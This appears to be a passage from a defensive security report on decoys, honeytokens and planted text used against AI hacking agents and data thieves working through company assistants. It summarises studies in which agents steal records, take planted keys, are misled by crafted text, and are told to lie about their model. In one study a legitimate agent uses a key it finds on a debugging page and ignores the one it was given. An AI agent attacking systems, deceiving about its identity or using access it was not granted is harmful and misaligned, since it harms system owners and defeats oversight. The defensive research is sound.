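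An assistant may hide some clues because it typically returns a few records at a time, often in its own words, so the thief may never see typing errors, file dates or the order of the records. But a thief can ask follow-up questions. A real customer who has bought drills for years will also appear in invoices, delivery notes and perhaps a complaint, while Margaret Hollis may appear in a single record. The company can invent those documents too, but each one makes it more likely that a legitimate user's question will retrieve her details and set off a false alarm.

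A company could test its own decoys fairly cheaply by showing an attacker, either a person or a current language model, ten records that include one decoy and asking which is fake. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. If the attacker's true success rate were 20%, about 70 trials would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The attacker should access the records through the assistant and be free to ask follow-up questions, because a test on printed records would miss the clues that only those questions reveal.

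## What AI-driven attackers do when they meet bait

An attacker who can't tell which items are fake may still avoid them all, because they have already found what they came for. More convincing decoys help against an attacker who recognises bait, but not against one who never needs it. For a planted credential to raise an alarm, the attacker has to come across it, try it, and do so where the defender will notice:

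*P*(alarm) = *P*(finds it) × *P*(tries it, if found) × *P*(defender notices, if tried).

Recognition tests mostly concern the second factor. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, AI agents attacked whole systems, and the results often depended on the first factor.

### A real key beside the decoys

For the four studies in *Optional Traps*, the independent researcher Raditio Ghifiardi built a small web service that released invented records to anyone with the right key. In the first study, the service had a real flaw, a debugging page that displayed the key. Ghifiardi placed decoys around it, including a backup file with a fake key and an internal service that looked out of date, and had a model with 9.7 billion parameters try to steal the records.

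The agent read the debugging page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did the same when Ghifiardi made one decoy return endless false leads. It never opened a decoy, so it had no chance to recognise one. Both runs used the same random seed and 8,030 tokens, so they are probably closer to one observation than two. In a run with no decoys the agent failed, but only because it sent its requests to the wrong address. The study shows that an agent can extract data without opening a decoy, but it does not establish how often this happens.

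In the second study, Ghifiardi put the bait where the real key had been. A 4-billion-parameter model attacked three versions of the service, 20 times each.

| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

When an attacker used the planted key, the service blocked that attacker for 15 minutes. In the one run without a block, the model read the planted key but sent a different one, which the service refused.

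The first study placed its bait beside the attacker's path, while the second placed it on the path. However, the second study's instructions told the agent about the debugging page. The figure of 19 out of 20 therefore measures how often an agent tries a planted key after being pointed towards it. An agent that had to search for the page would probably try the key less often.

### Why the hardened group matters

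The middle row of the table is the hardened control group, in which Ghifiardi closed the flaw and planted nothing. Without that group, the result would have looked like a triumph for bait. The 60 runs came in matched sets of three, and in all 20 sets the agent stole the records from the open service but not from the one with bait. If the two versions were equally easy to rob, the chance of all 20 differences going the same way would be

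2 × (1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000002.

But removing the page worked just as well. The bait prevented no additional thefts, and its contribution was to identify the attacker.

This result leaves open whether bait can prevent theft, because closing the flaw had already brought thefts to zero and bait could not lower them further. A company usually has other flaws it doesn't know about, and blocking an attacker who touches bait at one flaw might keep them from reaching the next. To measure that benefit, a researcher would have to leave a flaw open in both groups and add bait to only one group.

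Ghifiardi's third study tested part of this idea on Google's cloud. A scripted attacker that already held a working key logged in to a decoy, and the service refused its next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. That would be quick enough even for the thieves who tried decoy keys on Amazon Bedrock within ten seconds. But the script always logged in to the decoy, which a real attacker with a working key has no reason to do.

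### A legitimate agent takes the bait

In the fourth study, groups of AI agents attacked the service while one legitimate agent was using it. In one engagement, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, used the planted key it found there instead, and lost its access.

In another engagement, a legitimate agent running on a different model saw the planted key and left it alone. These cases are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they show that a legitimate agent can set off a trap even when it has everything it needs. The problem is probably worse for bait on the attacker's path, because a legitimate agent that is looking around can find a key in an obvious place as easily as an attacker can.

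The block on the legitimate agent was temporary, and Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence when customers use AI agents. The attackers in these engagements also didn't always test the defence properly. In one engagement, the service cut off three of five attackers between 39 and 59 seconds after showing them the planted key. The group stole nothing, but this doesn't show that the bait prevented theft, because all 90 of the group's export requests went to an address that didn't exist.

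### False leads that stopped an older agent

Planted text can prevent some attacks even when the real vulnerabilities are left unpatched. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tests 15 ways to hide things from attacking agents, lure them into revealing themselves or waste their time. Its software, CHeaT, plants such text.

One honeytoken is a password containing special characters that people and language models read differently. A person who copies it from the screen gets one version, and a model usually produces another, so the version an attacker tries shows whether a person or a model found it. Agents also often visited a planted web address that contained the words "thisIsATrap".

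In one study, researchers inserted 249 pieces of text into 17 kinds of material, such as file names, web pages and logs, and showed the altered material to three attack programs running on four models from 2024. The techniques worked 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. False information counted as a success once it entered the agent's notes, but a honeytoken usually raises an alarm only if the agent acts on it, so these rates don't measure how often honeytokens would raise alarms.

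Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ran complete attacks on 11 practice machines using the hacking program PentestGPT with the model GPT-4o. The agent broke in on 14 of 33 runs without planted text, and on none when each machine had ten planted items. They report this as 100% protection, although the agent had failed to break into four of the machines even without the defence.

By contrast, decoys beside a real flaw achieved nothing in Ghifiardi's first study, probably because the agent found the flaw almost at once. PentestGPT, an older agent, filled its notes with false leads before finding a flaw, and it tended to follow each lead to the end. In 20 trials, it consistently worked down through 250 nested folders because they had tempting names. Decoys beside a real flaw can therefore work if the attacker reaches them first and is easily distracted.

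Warning the agent gave mixed results. Without a warning, the planted text worked 84% of the time, and giving the agent excerpts from the researchers' paper reduced this only to 78%. Stricter instructions to avoid traps reduced it to 1%, but the agent then rejected 94% of harmless material and was useless as an attacker. The best compromise was a majority vote among several detectors, which let 14% of the traps work and rejected 25% of harmless material. An agent that meets ten independent traps would still fall for at least one with probability

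1 − (1 − 0.142)¹⁰ ≈ 78%.

The agent's difficulty may be partly due to GPT-4o's limits. Notes on what to look for worked much better for Cordeiro and colleagues' newer agent, although well-known honeypot programs are easier to describe in advance than invented text.

### Planted secrets in the attacker's report

ARTEX is an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents to hack systems. It appeared in July 2026, and criminals and spies were using it by late August. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a paper by researchers at Soongsil University, tested ARTEX against bait designed for each target.

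Before an attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, marked the pages most at risk, and planned fake pages and credentials. Ordinary software then monitored each visitor. If a visitor touched the bait or attacked a marked page, the software redirected all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, broke into 20 of 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 applications that the researchers had not used to design the defence, its successes fell from 15 to none. Many of its attacks still worked, but on the copies. Successes by Opus 4.8, another attacker, fell from 26 of 40 to 5 of 40.

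In the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic version of the defence, bait exposed the attacker 23 times, and a rule that detects attacks on marked pages did so 28 times. AgentShield's allowlist, also an ordinary rule, likewise caught more than its fake items did. The ARTEX researchers had no comparison group in which the software simply blocked the attacker after the same warning signs, so they can't say whether the copy worked better than blocking.

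Across 120 tasks with two versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine 30 times, including 20 times when none of its attacks had worked. In five of the 30 reports, it correctly called another item a decoy. In one case, it tried a planted administrator password, found that the login failed and labelled the password a decoy, but then reported a secret key from the same file as real.

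An agent that recognises one honeytoken may therefore still trust the next. An earlier questionnaire study by Prinos, Brush and Denton found that models kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. The study covered 21 models and 10,962 decisions, according to *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a summary from the researchers' employer, the security company Horizon3.ai. In the Soongsil tests, Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. However, its instructions differed from ARTEX's and its answers were recorded differently, so the model itself may not be the reason for its better record.

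If a false secret in the report is a live token, the operator may later set off the defender's alarm by trying it, even if the agent never did.

### A vendor's test of 59 attacks

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of a modified version of ARTEX in an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud account. The agents touched a decoy in every run. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the six models tested and 12 minutes 36 seconds for the sixth, GPT-6 Astra. In 11 runs, the agents still reached an objective, such as protected data.

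The company was testing its own product, and the design probably favoured contact with decoys. The account also contained nine traps built to attract, delay or mislead agents, so the test can't show how often agents would touch ordinary decoys. Agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys or traps, but the comparison doesn't show which additions caused the drop to 11.

An earlier test, in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), separates the effects better because its comparison group already had ordinary decoys. Agents reached an objective in 70 of that group's 71 runs. This fits Ghifiardi's finding that bait detects attackers without stopping them, at least when nobody responds to the alarm. In 41 of the runs, agents reached an objective within five minutes, so a later alert may be too late.

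Agents probably touched so many decoys because they began with a login that gave them few permissions and had to search the account for a way to gain more. Ghifiardi's first agent found a working key almost at once and stopped looking.

### Text meant to stop the agent

Some bait is meant to stop an attack as well as detect it. For *Context Bombs* (2026), Tracebit put short texts on sensitive subjects inside decoy secrets, so that reading one would trigger the attacking model's safety restrictions. In 152 runs across five models, the share of attacks that achieved anything fell from 91% to 15%. Tracebit had not tested models with those restrictions removed. The decoy sends its alert whether or not the text works.

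Tracebit's later test also included a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. With the report, four models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 without it. An agent's tendency to avoid traps can therefore protect real data too, as long as the agent accepts the false report.

Text addressed to an attacking agent can also reveal the trap. When Pasquini and colleagues planted instructions asking agents to identify themselves, every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of 21 runs the agent then called the machine a honeypot.

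### Identifying the attacker's model

Pasquini and colleagues got much better results by making the request for the model's name part of a normal procedure. One of their decoy services offers login details for a company's computers, but visitors must first name the model they are using and write several routine documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. In a direct comparison, this procedure obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, while the planted instructions obtained it in none of 30.

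Agents often give a false name at first, usually that of a retired model. The software therefore ignores common false names and accepts the first plausible one. If it finds none, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It counts short sequences of letters in the text and turns the counts into a list of numbers, *f*. It has a similar list *T*ₘ for each known model *m*, and an average list *μ* for all the samples. It picks the model with the highest value of

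cos(*f* − *μ*, *T*ₘ − *μ*),

which measures how closely the agent's departures from average writing match that model's. Among 15 models, writing alone identified the right one 45% of the time on one service and 54% on another, where guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Names and writing together were right in 91% and 92% of runs.

An attacker can instruct the agent to lie about its model. Six models given this instruction gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by writing was still right 77% of the time, though that figure may be too high because the software already had writing samples from all six models on the same service.

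Another decoy service identified which program connected the model to its tools, and was right in 92% of runs with four such programs. It planted credentials in different formats. Some programs hide part of a password before the model reads it, each in its own way. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened password, the way it was shortened shows which program the agent uses. The service also measured how long the agent waited for a slow reply.

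This information can help a company link attacks or choose bait that a particular model tends to take. It doesn't identify a person, since many people use the same models and programs.

### What carries over to an assistant

All these agents attacked websites, servers or cloud accounts. None tried to copy customer records through a company's assistant, so applying the experiments' results to the 50 invented customers is an inference.

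Attackers should also be more likely to take decoy customer records that are on the way to what they want. Someone copying the whole customer list will take the decoys too, but someone who wants one real customer's address doesn't need the decoy record for Margaret Hollis, however convincing it is.

The company can also follow Ghifiardi's order, first removing any database password from the system prompt and then putting a live token in its place. Removing the password protects the database, and the token can expose someone who finds it in an extracted prompt and tries it. This suits an assistant that only answers questions, because one with a database tool might try the token itself, as Ghifiardi's legitimate agent did, and cause a false alarm.

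A hijacked assistant doesn't need to call a fake tool when a real one can do the job, which is probably why fake tools raised so few of the alarms in Rassul and Rashid's tests.

Tracebit's times are a poor guide to how soon decoys would catch someone stealing data through an assistant. An agent in a cloud account can often list what is there and try each key, while an assistant returns only a few records at a time. At five random records per question, a thief would need 28 questions for an even chance of seeing one of the 50 decoys. Seeing a decoy record also doesn't set off an alarm by itself, whereas trying a planted key does.

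Briefly blocking a suspected thief is safer than sending them to a copy filled with invented customers, because a real customer who triggered the switch by mistake would get false answers about her own orders. Neither measure stops a thief who can return as a new visitor. The Soongsil researchers acknowledge this weakness in their own system, which they tested only with attackers it could always identify.

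Pasquini and colleagues' analysis of writing might help identify an AI agent that sends an assistant long questions, although they didn't test this. It would help much less against prompt injection, because the company's own model writes the tool calls, and the company already knows which model that is.
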